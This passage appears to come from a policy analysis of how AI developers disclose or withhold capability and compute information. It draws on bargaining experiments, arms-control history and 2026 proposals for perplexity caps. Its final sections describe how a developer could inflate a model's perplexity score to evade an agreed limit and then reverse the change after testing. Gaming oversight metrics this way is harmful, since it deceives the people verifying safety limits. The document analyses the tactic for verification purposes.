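This is also indirect evidence about the ratchet effect, which involves the same trade-off between using private information now and being worse off later for having revealed it. The Strasbourg players responded to that trade-off in the right direction. However, players in a zero-sum game can't offer to pay for the truth, so the experiment can't show whether a counterpart would find full disclosure too expensive, as Laffont and Tirole's regulator does.

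AI developers would have months to think and could look up the right strategy for a game this simple. But they would not get 20 attempts at the same game, and nobody would tell them the odds beforehand or the truth afterwards. They too would probably reveal less when they expect more rounds. It is less clear whether they would be better than students at leaving an advantage unused, particularly when a company has customers waiting for its next model.

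### When one side knows how much there is to share

In the bargaining experiments, two players divide a sum of money, usually called the pie, and only one of them knows its size. If they can't agree, both get nothing. Economists call a failure to agree a *strike*.

Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991), in *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, asked when strikes serve a purpose. Suppose two players are dividing a pie worth $6 or $2 with equal probability, and only one of them knows which. The uninformed player can demand up to $2, which even the small pie covers, or demand nearly $6 and get nothing if the pie is small. The larger demand is worth up to $3 on average, so it may be sensible to risk a strike. If the small pie were $4, the safe demand would be worth up to $4, and strikes would only waste money. Forsythe and colleagues compared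 games of both kinds and found that this distinction helped greatly to explain when strikes occurred. They also found that subjects differed substantially in altruism and in their attitude to risk, which fits poorly with models that assume each side knows everything about the other except one fact.

*Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2019) extended this work to six pie sizes. Each pair had ten seconds to agree. Either player could make an offer at any time, but the players could communicate only through these offers, which both could see. In any equilibrium, whatever the procedure, the informed player must have no reason to behave as if the pie were a different size. This condition is enough for a prediction even when bargaining has so few rules.

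With pies of $6 and $2, let d₆ and d₂ be the chances of a deal for each pie, and x₆ and x₂ the amounts that the uninformed player can expect. The informed player must not gain by passing off a large pie as small, or a small one as large:

6d₆ − x₆ ≥ 6d₂ − x₂

2d₂ − x₂ ≥ 2d₆ − x₆

Adding the two lines gives 4(d₆ − d₂) ≥ 0, so deals must be at least as likely for the large pie as for the small one. Strikes were in fact rarer when the pie was larger.

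The same reasoning shows that equal shares require some talks to fail. If the players always split the pie equally, an informed player with a $6 pie can claim it is only $2, hand over $1 and keep $5 instead of $3. Lying stops being more profitable only if talks over the $2 pie fail at least 40% of the time. If talks never fail, the uninformed player has to get the same amount whatever the size of the pie. In the experiment, players split small pies equally. With large pies, most payoffs were close either to an equilibrium that favours equal shares or to one that favours reaching a deal.

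In talks about a cap, the pie corresponds to what the developer gains from a deal, not to its capability. A strong developer gains less from a cap, so its pie is smaller and talks with it should fail more often. This happens in the opening cap example, where a race follows two times in three if the developer is strong and two times in nine if it is weak. The laboratory result therefore supports the prediction that talks are most likely to fail with a strong developer, whose restraint matters most.

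Camerer and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict strikes from how each pair bargained early in the game. Its predictions were about as accurate as those based on the size of the pie, and combining the two improved accuracy further. A developer's pattern of offers might similarly help predict deadlock. But the statistical model was trained on many short games between strangers, and no comparable record of talks between AI developers exists.

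In one series of earlier experiments on free-form bargaining, reviewed by Camerer and colleagues, 10% to 20% of talks failed although theory predicted that none would. The players were dividing points that were worth more money to one of them than to the other, and many talks failed because each player preferred the idea of fairness that suited them, equal points or equal money. AI developers could get stuck in the same way if the larger one wants everyone to scrap the same number of chips and the smaller one wants everyone to scrap the same percentage.

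Most agreements also came just before a known deadline, although the simplest screening models predict almost immediate agreement. When both sides had secrets, people who could talk face to face or exchange messages freely reached agreement more often than theory predicts, perhaps because many people dislike lying to someone they are talking to. A negotiator who reports to a board or a government may feel this reluctance less strongly.

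In the pie games, unlike in an AI race, a player who walks away gets nothing, however strong. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) uses a design closer to the cap example. Two subjects negotiate over a resource, and if they end up in conflict, their privately known strengths determine what each gets. Before making demands, they send each other messages about their strength that nobody can check. In another version, they send the messages to a mediator, who recommends a settlement. According to the theory behind the experiment, a mediator can make peace more likely even with no money, no power of enforcement and less information than either side. This is plausible partly because a weak party can admit its weakness to the mediator without telling its opponent. For AI developers, mediation would be much easier to arrange than the binding commitments that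 DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, though the mediator would have to keep the secret.

### Simulated races to advanced AI

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which teams act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and as technology companies, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the three senior facilitators learned from 43 games, nearly 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. An outside specialist drew out these lessons through structured questioning of the facilitators.

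Theft of trained models or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in the games, and players made widespread use of cyberattacks, mostly for espionage. In most models of disclosure, the informed developer decides what its counterpart learns. If the counterpart may already have stolen the trained model, the developer no longer knows what is still secret and gains less by staying silent. It might even do better to disclose the model early and get something in return.

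Companies in the games tended to stress safety to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. Cooperation usually happened only when governments imposed it. Even after teams agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. This is roughly what one would expect when an agreement depends on declarations that nobody can check.

The games also often ended with rival national blocs, with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. A team that expected this would have good reason to hide how close it was to winning, much as in Slantchev's account of feigned weakness. But several teams often reached the decisive technology at the same time, so a clear leader with something to hide may be less common than the models suggest.

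The 43 games should not be counted as 43 observations of how an AI race goes. The findings are the facilitators' impressions, reported in words such as "often" and "common" rather than as rates that could be compared with a prediction. The designers built a race into the rules, and one purpose of the exercise is to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so players may race and deceive each other partly because the game invites them to. They also have little of their own at stake.

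The length of a game matters too. Games lasted four to five hours on average, and everybody knew that they would end that day. The Strasbourg players almost always waited until the last round to use their secrets. People who will never meet again in the same roles have a similar reason to break agreements, while companies that expect to negotiate for years have more to lose by doing so.

*Intelligence Rising* is more useful for finding possibilities that a model leaves out, such as theft, than for testing predictions. To test a prediction, the organisers could instead run the same scenario many times, give inspectors to a randomly chosen half of the groups, and count how many teams in each half ran a secret programme.

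## What arms control talks between states show

Governments have negotiated for decades over weapons that each side could partly hide. The stakes were far higher than in Strasbourg, where a player could win ten euros. Open archives, inspections and, in one case, an invasion later revealed much of what the governments hid. Four sets of talks lasted long enough for us to follow disclosure from one round to the next.

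### American figures for Soviet missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). Aumann and his colleagues had finished their reports on disarmament for the US government the year before. The talks produced an interim agreement in 1972 and a second treaty, SALT II, in 1979.

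For most of that time, the two delegations worked largely from American figures for Soviet forces. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, a State Department record of the final bargaining over the 1972 agreement, contains an odd example. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, explained to the Soviet ambassador and a deputy minister several ways of counting their own missile submarines. Two of his options differed over where to count 100 missiles on older boats, but he told them that both would leave them with 62 submarines and 950 missiles.

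Some Soviet negotiators knew less about Soviet forces than the Americans did. In a National Security Archive transcript of a later conference, a speaker from the Soviet side recalled that none of the diplomats, not even the top ambassadors, knew what Soviet military doctrine was. An AI company's negotiators might similarly not know what systems its research staff have.

In the SALT talks, the Americans already knew how many missiles and submarines the Soviets had because satellites could photograph silos and submarine yards. The Soviets therefore gained little by withholding these numbers, but they also had little reason to disclose them. An American interviewee in *At the Negotiating Table for SALT* (2020), an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, thought the Soviets mainly wanted recognition as equals of the United States, while the Americans treated the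 talks as a technical exercise.

The Soviets were more protective of what satellites couldn't see. In the first round of SALT they refused to define exactly what counted as a "heavy" missile, which left them more freedom in designing the next generation. They also encrypted telemetry, the measurements a missile radios back during a test flight. An American negotiator says in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviets offered in December 1978 not to encrypt any data the treaty's provisions covered, but then kept the data the Americans wanted out of those provisions. The negotiator, who thought the treaty gave away too much, calls the offer meaningless. When President Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits in 1986, encrypted telemetry was among the violations he cited, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

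The Soviets finally signed a set of figures in June 1979. The agreed data base, as published by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), lists both sides' forces as of 1 November 1978, and each side added a new declaration on the day of signing.

| Weapons | United States, November 1978 | Soviet Union, November 1978 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
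| of these, for missiles with several warheads | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| of these, for missiles with several warheads | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,284 | 2,504 | 2,504 |

Little of this can have surprised the Americans. The declaration was useful because it gave both sides the same starting point for cuts. The treaty allowed each side 2,400 launchers and bombers at first and 2,250 from 1981, so the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 of its 2,504. If it had never accepted that total, it could have claimed later that some of those 254 had never existed.

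The figures also went out of date slowly. In the seven and a half months between the two Soviet counts, launchers for missiles with several warheads rose from 704 to 752, or by 7%. At its recent pace of growth, OpenAI's compute would more than double in that time. The negotiators still planned to update the data base at each regular session of a joint commission, according to a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Agreed Statement*. The treaty never came into force, so these updates never began.

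Neither side would have admitted inspectors. The Carter administration argued that American intelligence would discover any significant cheating in time to respond. Gan's model of a pause uses the same idea in its response window. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a critical account, describes how officials compared incoming intelligence with the treaty's provisions and sent their recommendations to the president. Whether to act on a suspicion was then a political decision.

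### A missing 150,000 soldiers

Soldiers were much harder to count than missile silos. The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) began in Vienna on 30 October 1973 between twelve NATO countries and the seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) covers the first seven years of the talks, most of which the two sides spent arguing over how many troops the Pact had in Central Europe.

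| Date | Who gave the figure | Warsaw Pact ground troops | NATO ground troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1973 | NATO, at the talks | 925,000 | 777,000 |
| June 1976 | Warsaw Pact, at the talks | 805,000 | None given |
| August 1976 | CIA, in a briefing | 950,000 | 790,000 |
| December 1976 | NATO, at the talks | Over 150,000 more than the Pact's own figure | About 770,000 |

The CIA's figures are from CIA (1976). The last NATO total is from *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned* (The Press, 1976), a New Zealand newspaper report. According to the same report, the Pact had refused for two and a half years to give any figures. When both sides updated their data in June 1980, the gap was still about 150,000.

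NATO's estimates also changed. In 1974 American intelligence agencies raised their estimate of Soviet tanks in the region from 8,600 to 9,100 and planned to revise it every quarter, according to a CIA (1974) memorandum written to support the talks. But a 6% correction is far too small to explain a disagreement over one soldier in six.

The form of the limit NATO proposed strengthened the Pact's usual incentive to understate its troop numbers. NATO wanted both sides to come down to a common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops, so if the Pact had admitted to having 150,000 more troops, it would have had to withdraw all 150,000. The Pact at first proposed that each side cut about 17% instead, and then the same admission would have required it to withdraw only about 25,000 more.

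In June 1978 the Warsaw Pact accepted the common ceiling on condition that NATO accepted the Pact's figures, leaving only the troop counts in dispute. By its own figures, the Pact would have reached the ceiling by withdrawing 105,000 troops. By NATO's count, it needed to withdraw more than 260,000, so it would still have been at least 155,000 above the ceiling.

Both sides may have counted honestly by their own rules. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, while the Pact counted everyone who did a job that ground forces normally do, which could leave out some people in uniform. To test this, NATO asked for figures broken down to division level. The two sides had already exchanged some breakdowns in March 1978, which showed that the gap was widest for Soviet and Polish troops, but the Pact refused to go further. It said NATO was using the dispute to learn how its forces were organised,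 and NATO couldn't promise that the next set of figures would settle anything. The Pact also dismissed on-the-spot checks as an excuse for spying. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this sort of refusal, but a government with something to hide would have given the same reasons.

Bluth, a historian who worked through East German military files, describes how Warsaw Pact members handled the dispute while trying to preserve their advantages and constrain the West German army.

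But neither side was in a hurry to settle. The Nixon administration used the talks to argue against withdrawing American troops without getting Soviet withdrawals in return. The Soviet Union joined mainly because NATO had made the talks a condition for a separate conference on European security that Moscow wanted. In bargaining theory, parties make concessions because delay hurts them, and here delay did them little harm. The talks ended in February 1989 without an agreement.

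### Why the Pact published its figures

By then the Pact's leaders had changed their minds about secrecy. On 15 July 1988 its defence ministers discussed publishing their military data, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988). "We can no longer hide anything," Dmitry Yazov, the Soviet minister, told his colleagues. He said the figures had to be accurate because NATO already knew them to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. Western intelligence would notice if the Pact published too little and accuse it of lying, and on-site inspectors would expose it if it published too much.

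If Yazov was right about how much NATO knew, the Pact could no longer have concealed 150,000 soldiers. Disputing the number could still delay an agreement, but not improve its terms for the Pact.

NATO was first to publish a count of both sides' forces, in November 1988. Its secretary general said he hoped to persuade the Warsaw Pact to do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*. The Pact published its count on 30 January 1989, in a full page of Pravda. The figures below are from the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*.

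| Weapons in Europe | Pact's count of its own | Pact's count of NATO's | NATO's count of the Pact's | NATO's count of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 59,470 | 30,690 | 51,500 | 16,424 |
| Artillery, mortars and rocket launchers | 71,560 | 57,060 | 43,400 | 14,458 |

The Warsaw Pact called the balance of forces "rough parity", although it admitted to more tanks and guns than NATO thought it had. It supported this claim by counting light tanks and smaller guns, of which NATO had a great many, and by including navies in the manpower totals. Even so, it had twice as many tanks as NATO by its own count, and three times as many by NATO's.

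The published figures match what the ministers had told each other in private. Yazov had put the Pact's lead at about 30,000 tanks and its artillery advantage at roughly 1.2 to 1. The table gives 28,780 and 1.25 to 1. So the Pact probably published numbers it believed, but chose and grouped them to suit its argument.

NATO's commander said he definitely didn't agree about parity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*. But *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*, also in the Los Angeles Times, quotes an American official who placed the figures "in the right ballpark". They were close enough to negotiate with. New talks opened in Vienna in March, and a treaty followed in November 1990. It limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, but not troops.

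### Declare, inspect, update

Yazov could speak of on-site checks because they had just begun. Two weeks before the ministers met, American inspectors had arrived in the Soviet Union under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range weapons, used a similar procedure.

| Step | INF Treaty | START |
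|---|---|---|
| Date for which the first figures are valid | 1 November 1987 | 1 September 1990 |
| Signature | 8 December 1987 | 31 July 1991 |
| Entry into force | 1 June 1988 | 5 December 1994 |
| Updated figures | Within 30 days of entry into force | Within 30 days of entry into force |
| Baseline inspections | Between 30 and 90 days after entry into force | Over 120 days in the first half of 1995 |
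| Later updates | Every six months | Every six months |

A memorandum attached to each treaty listed the weapons site by site. In the baseline inspections, each side visited the other's declared sites and compared what was there with the list. After that, inspectors could return at short notice, and they named the site only after landing in the country. The INF Treaty at first allowed up to 20 of these short-notice inspections a year.

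Inspectors don't have to visit many sites for this to work. If a government had falsified its entries for five sites out of 100, and inspectors chose 20 of the 100 at random, they would visit at least one of the five 68% of the time. The government has to write the false entries before it knows which sites inspectors will choose.

By 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union had also let foreign inspectors watch, after decades of calling inspection a cover for espionage. START later settled the old dispute over telemetry. Each side agreed, with some exceptions, to stop encrypting telemetry from its missile test flights and to hand over recordings of it.

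But inspectors could visit only the places on the list. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. The Soviet Union had transferred them before it signed and hadn't mentioned them during the talks. Inspectors could not have found them by visiting declared Soviet bases. A developer that moved chips to a friendly company just before a baseline count would be exploiting the same gap.

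Governments were also careful about who else saw the figures. In March 2011, after the first exchange under a later treaty, New START, an American official said all the exchanges were classified. *Where is the New START data* (2011), an independent analyst's post on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, called this policy "absolutely scandalous". The United States later published overall totals. A confidential exchange would spare AI developers some of the trouble of having two audiences, since a company could tell its counterpart things it wouldn't want investors or other competitors to hear.

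New START also shows that declarations can continue for a while after inspections stop. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted, but the two governments kept exchanging data until Russia suspended the treaty in early 2023. Each side could still check many of the entries by satellite and wanted to keep receiving the other's data.

### Iraq's incomplete declarations

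In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It also required Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons programme. Sanctions would continue until inspectors confirmed that the weapons, missiles and any nuclear programme were gone. Iraq declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles, and denied having any biological weapons or a nuclear weapons programme.

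That summer it secretly destroyed much of what it hadn't declared. No inspectors were present and it kept few records, so destroying the weapons also destroyed the evidence.

Iraq then admitted things one at a time, mostly after others had discovered them. In June 1991 inspectors caught trucks carrying away equipment for enriching uranium, and in July Iraq acknowledged an enrichment programme. In March 1992, under pressure from the Security Council, it admitted the secret destruction. In July 1995, after inspectors had traced huge imports of material for growing bacteria, it admitted making biological agents. A month later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also loaded the agents into weapons, and it handed over more than half a million pages of documents.

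Each admission was at least truer than the one before, but each made the next less believable because it proved that Iraq's earlier "full, final and complete" disclosure had been incomplete. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. When they returned in November 2002, Iraq gave them a declaration of about 12,000 pages that contained little new. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had claimed, and nobody could show what had happened to those bombs.

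Iraq would have submitted the same declaration whether it had no weapons or had hidden them well, so only searching could distinguish the two cases. Suppose a government was 60% sure Iraq had weapons, and a few months of searching had a 50% chance of finding them if they existed. One fruitless search would lower its belief to 43%, a second to 27% and a third to 16%. The real inspectors had less than four months before the invasion of March 2003, and carried out more than 700 inspections in that time. A government that expected Iraq to outwit the inspectors would have learned nothing from fruitless inspections, however many there were.

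The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies sent to look for the weapons after the invasion, found no stockpiles. Its final report, in 2004, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991 and had wanted above all to end the sanctions. It also concluded that Saddam had hoped to restart the programmes once the sanctions ended, though the group found no written plan. According to the report, he had also wanted to keep Iran unsure what weapons he had, and he told an FBI interrogator much the same. This would make Iraq a case of deliberate ambiguity, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

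Koblentz, on whom Coe and Vaynman rely, attributes the obstruction to Saddam's fear for his own safety instead. The Survey Group's account depends heavily on prisoners explaining themselves after a defeat, and Saddam had reason to say he was outwitting Iran rather than hiding from his own people. Both accounts could be partly true, since different officials obstructed the inspectors for different reasons. Some of them also didn't know the truth. According to the Survey Group, Saddam surprised his generals shortly before the war by telling them that Iraq had no such weapons.

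Whatever the motive, Iraq suffered the consequences of both disarming and deceiving. It had given up most of its weapons by the end of 1991, but it lived under sanctions for another eleven years and was then invaded over weapons it no longer had. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and almost 4,500 American soldiers died in the war and its aftermath.

### Whether checking or disclosure came first

When a state accepted the other side's declaration, it could already check the figures, or both sides had agreed that it would be able to later. The United States had been counting Soviet silos by satellite for years when the Soviet Union signed the SALT II figures. The two governments exchanged the INF figures seven months before the baseline inspections, knowing that inspectors would follow. By contrast, the Warsaw Pact presented its troop figures in 1976 with no agreed way to check them, and NATO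 never believed them.

Expecting inspectors doesn't always make a state declare honestly. Iraq knew in April 1991 that inspectors were coming and still made a false declaration. It may have thought the risk was small, since international inspectors had visited its main nuclear site for years without discovering the weapons programme. The audit example depends on how likely the declaring party thinks detection is, and Iraq revised its view only after the new inspectors had caught it lying.

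Disclosure came in steps, with long gaps between them. The Soviet Union waited almost ten years to sign a set of figures in SALT, and the Warsaw Pact waited more than twelve years between giving its first troop totals and publishing figures in Pravda. This pattern is closer to the bursts and gaps that Deneckere and Liang predict, or to Iraq's habit of confessing when caught, than to the steady release of information in Mertens and Zamir's repeated game. It arises partly because a government ministry releases an approved table on a particular day. Information may have come out more gradually through informal conversations that left fewer records.

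Four cases are too few to separate the effect of verification from the effects of other changes at the time. The INF Treaty, the Pact's figures and START all date from the years when Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union and wanted agreements for economic and political reasons. He both accepted inspectors and released data, so a change of leader might explain both. The three sets of Cold War talks also had the same two main parties, so they aren't fully independent observations. And historians know these cases well because they ended in a treaty, a famous deadlock or a war, while talks that failed quietly after a few meetings have left much less to study.

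Missiles are also unusually easy to count, because a silo stays in place for decades and a treaty can define it in a sentence. Negotiators in Vienna could not agree on how to count soldiers in fifteen years of talks, and AI developers would face harder definitions. They would have to decide whose total includes a chip that one company owns and another rents, and whether a model with new fine-tuning is a second model. Capabilities have no agreed unit. If two developers exchange figures before settling these questions, they could, like the delegations in Vienna, be unable to tell whether a discrepancy comes from a different counting rule or a lie.

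## What AI developers have revealed and withheld

AI developers publish some facts and share others in confidence with chosen outsiders. For the rest, outsiders must rely on leaks and estimates. Unlike the delegations in Vienna, developers have not yet given each other tables of their holdings.

### Training compute since 2023

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute from its technical report, citing competition and safety. Leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

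The same article gives an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. This fits Epoch AI's later estimates, which imply about 435,000 H100-equivalents at that time, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both numbers come from the same organisation.

Other large developers followed OpenAI into silence. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard run by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, gave developers an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. IBM got 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. (The index changed its questions and its list of companies between the two editions, so the fall exaggerates any change in behaviour.)

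The companies with the most chips mostly don't publish how many they have. If unraveling held, they would, and the others would look weak. The drawbacks of disclosure may outweigh the benefits, or outside estimates may already give these companies most of the credit they would gain by disclosing.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy American export rules. It put the cost at about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments. A month later Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which the export rules barred it from buying. SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of that generation, but thought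 only about 10,000 were H100s.

These claims hardly conflict, because DeepSeek was describing a single training run and its critics were describing its total stock of chips. The run's 2.8 million chip-hours amount to 57 days on 2,048 chips, and that many chips would be 4% of a stock of 50,000.

Outsiders could test whether the training run was plausible because DeepSeek published the model. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so 37 billion active parameters and a reported 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion operations per second over the reported chip-hours, or about a third of its rated speed at ordinary precision. That is a normal rate, so the claim could well be true, though the token count, like the chip-hours, is DeepSeek's own figure.

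No outsider is publicly known to have counted DeepSeek's chips. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that the company had access to large volumes of Nvidia H100s. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That September, DeepSeek acknowledged in material accompanying a *Nature* paper that it also owned A100s.

Each side stood to gain from its version. A small number made DeepSeek's engineers look brilliant and its suppliers law-abiding, while a large one suited Americans who wanted stricter export controls or didn't want to believe they had been outdone on a small budget.

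### Three sets of talks in 2026

The standards body of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is still only a plan, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord at the end of September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a four-point plan within a self-regulatory framework. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

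On 3 December officials and the signatories met and set dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls on models that access outside systems in unexpected ways |
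| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

None of these steps requires signatories to tell each other anything about their models or chips. Each company also hires its own auditor, whereas under the INF Treaty the two governments inspected each other. An auditor's approval will reassure a rival only if the rival trusts an auditor it didn't choose and knows what the auditor was allowed to see.

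The third set of talks is between the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that in September the two governments agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. It is unclear from public statements whether that exchange took place. At the end of November, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, praised the White House for the incident hotline and for encouraging further cooperation, but he mentioned no agreement on limits (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

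The announced terms don't include a declaration of compute, which would be difficult to get. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining its export controls. American officials would then learn from a Chinese chip declaration which controls had failed. It makes sense for DeepSeek to say little about the chips it owns for the same reason.

### OpenAI publishes its curve

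On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures that AI companies usually guard closely. The figures show how well each generation of OpenAI's base models (models after pretraining, before further training for particular uses) predicts text kept out of training. He wanted rivals to agree on common limits and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

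To measure log-perplexity, take the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Then e^(−L) is the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the right token. The table shows this probability for each level, assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice. Pachocki gives the first three levels, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the last two from the same post.

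| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | At least 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| One recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
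| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | More abilities, which OpenAI can't yet name |

The gains look small because they are averages over every token, and most tokens are easy. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

Rivals learned more from OpenAI's graph than from the round numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It then shows a large improvement up to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to an internal model. OpenAI thus disclosed roughly when its pretraining started improving again and that it had a better model internally. It withheld how it made these improvements, much as the United States let the Soviets see that stealth worked without showing them how.

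### What the figure leaves out

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of the measure, quoted in Mint's *Explained*. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses advances made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score.

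The lowest error a model can reach is unknown, which matters for setting a limit. This floor is above zero because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect predictor. If the floor is 0.6, a model that improves from 0.8 to 0.7 has removed half of its avoidable error. If the floor is 0.3, the same improvement removes only a fifth. Equal steps between limits could therefore allow very different gains in ability.

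Scores are also hard to compare between companies because each developer cuts text into tokens in its own way. If a model's errors over a file add up to 900, its average error per token is 0.90 when the file is cut into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 when it is cut into 900 longer ones, although the predictions are equally good. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its own change of scheme between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it did not, and the newer scheme produces fewer tokens, the flat part of the curve would hide some real progress.

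The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible because OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. The sample also comes from OpenAI's internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*. Newer models train on more code, so their scores on this sample may improve faster than their general ability.

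Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the test, because both the text and the base models are private. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep the text private, since a rival could train on a published test and score well without being any more capable. But it could let an evaluator run its models on text written after their training ended. That would turn the published scores into hard information, though it wouldn't prove that OpenAI isn't withholding a better model.

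### What a cap on perplexity would do

Critics of the proposal object that developers would keep improving their models in other ways. To estimate how much, Ivanov fitted a linear regression to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The regression predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results, from the model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity. It explains 90% of the variation in scores.

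At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Ivanov divided the first rate by the second and got 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when he measured perplexity on web pages or miscellaneous text instead of code, which partly reduces the concern about OpenAI's sample.

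If this held for the leading companies, the index would still rise by about 14 points during a two-year cap, instead of 27. The cap would halve the speed of progress at most, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put their money and best researchers into everything else, which might well speed up the remaining half. Ivanov calls the transfer to closed models "far from given".

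A cap also reverses the incentive to report honestly. Today OpenAI looks stronger when its score is lower. Once crossing a limit has consequences, a developer near the limit would rather have a higher score, and it can easily get one. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model has infinite perplexity no matter how capable it is.

A developer could do this more subtly by making its model reserve 10% of its probability for nonsense. Every correct token would then get at most nine tenths of the probability it had, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the score. A model at 0.76 would score about 0.87, above an agreed limit of 0.8, and the developer could undo the change after the test. To detect this, an inspector would have to examine the model as well as its score.

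### Whether any rival has followed

By the end of November, none of OpenAI's rivals had published comparable figures. Other companies' measurements are not available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. On 30 November, Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. The Vanguard USA found no indication in OpenAI's post, or in TechCrunch's report on it, that any other developer had agreed to the proposal.

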